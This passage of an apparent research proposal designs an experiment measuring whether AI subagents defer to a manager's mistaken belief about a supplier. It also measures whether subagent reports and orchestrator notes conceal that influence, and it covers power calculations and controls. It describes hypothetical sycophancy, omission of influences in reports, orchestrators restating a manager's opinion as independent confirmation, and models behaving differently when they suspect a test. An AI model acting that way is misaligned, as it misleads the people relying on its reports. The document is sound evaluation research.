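4. An orchestrator reads the subagent's report and writes a note to the manager.

The main measure is the adoption rate, the share of runs in which the subagent concludes that the firm is sound. Some subagents will miss the loan whatever the brief contains, so the effect of the belief is the difference in adoption rate between the two groups. The logs would help explain that difference. If subagents that received the belief opened fewer files, the belief changed how they searched. If they opened the same files and still approved the firm, it probably changed how they read the evidence.

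The second measure is disclosure. Two people would read each subagent's report and the orchestrator's note, and record whether each document omits the manager's belief, mentions it, or states that it influenced the conclusion. A subagent might write "I started from the manager's view that the firm is sound", and the orchestrator might shorten this to "a separate check found the firm sound". Scoring only the orchestrator's note would then wrongly attribute the omission to the subagent.

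### How many runs it would take

Suppose that 10% of subagents approve an unsound firm after the neutral brief, and that the manager's belief raises this to 15%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power of the test), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of runs needed in each group is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

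Here p₁ and p₂ are the two adoption rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 10% and 15%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175 and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 683 runs per group. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 686, so researchers should plan for about 690.

| Adoption with the neutral brief | Adoption with the manager's belief | Runs needed per group |
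|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 3,840 |
| 10% | 15% | about 690 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |

Many existing studies are too small to detect modest effects. *AgentDecept* averages about 80 task versions for each kind of pressure. If a model misled users in 10% of tasks without pressure, a comparison of that size would reliably detect an increase only if the rate reached about 27% with pressure.

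The calculation assumes the runs are independent. Ten runs on each of 69 suppliers would give less information than one run on each of 690, because runs on the same file tend to end the same way. Using every file once with each brief also ensures neither group gets the harder cases.

Disclosure would be harder to measure than adoption. If 15% of the 690 subagents with the manager's belief approved the firm, that would be about 104 approvals, but about 69 of those subagents would probably have approved it anyway. The belief would account for only about 35 approvals, and researchers couldn't tell exactly which ones. If half of the 104 reports mentioned the belief, the margin of error on that share would be about 10 percentage points. Researchers who cared most about disclosure would need more runs, or files on which the belief had a stronger effect.

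### Separating deference from copying

A higher adoption rate wouldn't by itself show sycophancy, because models also pick up claims from a prompt when nobody important made them. A third group could receive the same claim from an unverified online directory. If the manager's belief had a larger effect than the directory's listing, the subagent would be giving extra weight to the person it was working for, whereas equal effects would mean it was only picking up what it read. Two main comparisons, each with a stricter significance threshold of 2.5%, would raise the required sample to about 830 runs per group.

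The experiment would also need some sound firms that the manager believes are sound. Otherwise a subagent could score well by contradicting her every time, a weakness that several existing studies share.

Invented suppliers may also make a subagent suspect a test and search more carefully than it would in real use. Researchers could reduce this risk by adapting the accounts of real firms and hiding the evidence among ordinary documents. They should also repeat the experiment with an open model, whose complete reasoning they can read. They could then check whether a subagent that did not mention the manager's belief in its report had acknowledged it in its reasoning trace.

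Because the researchers write the briefs, this design would show what happens once a belief reaches the subagent, but not how often that happens. A second stage could start from the manager's message and let a live orchestrator write the brief. Some orchestrators would omit her opinion, some would pass it on as hers, and some would state it as fact. Researchers could count each outcome and follow every run through to the final note to measure the share of her mistaken beliefs that come back to her as independent confirmation.
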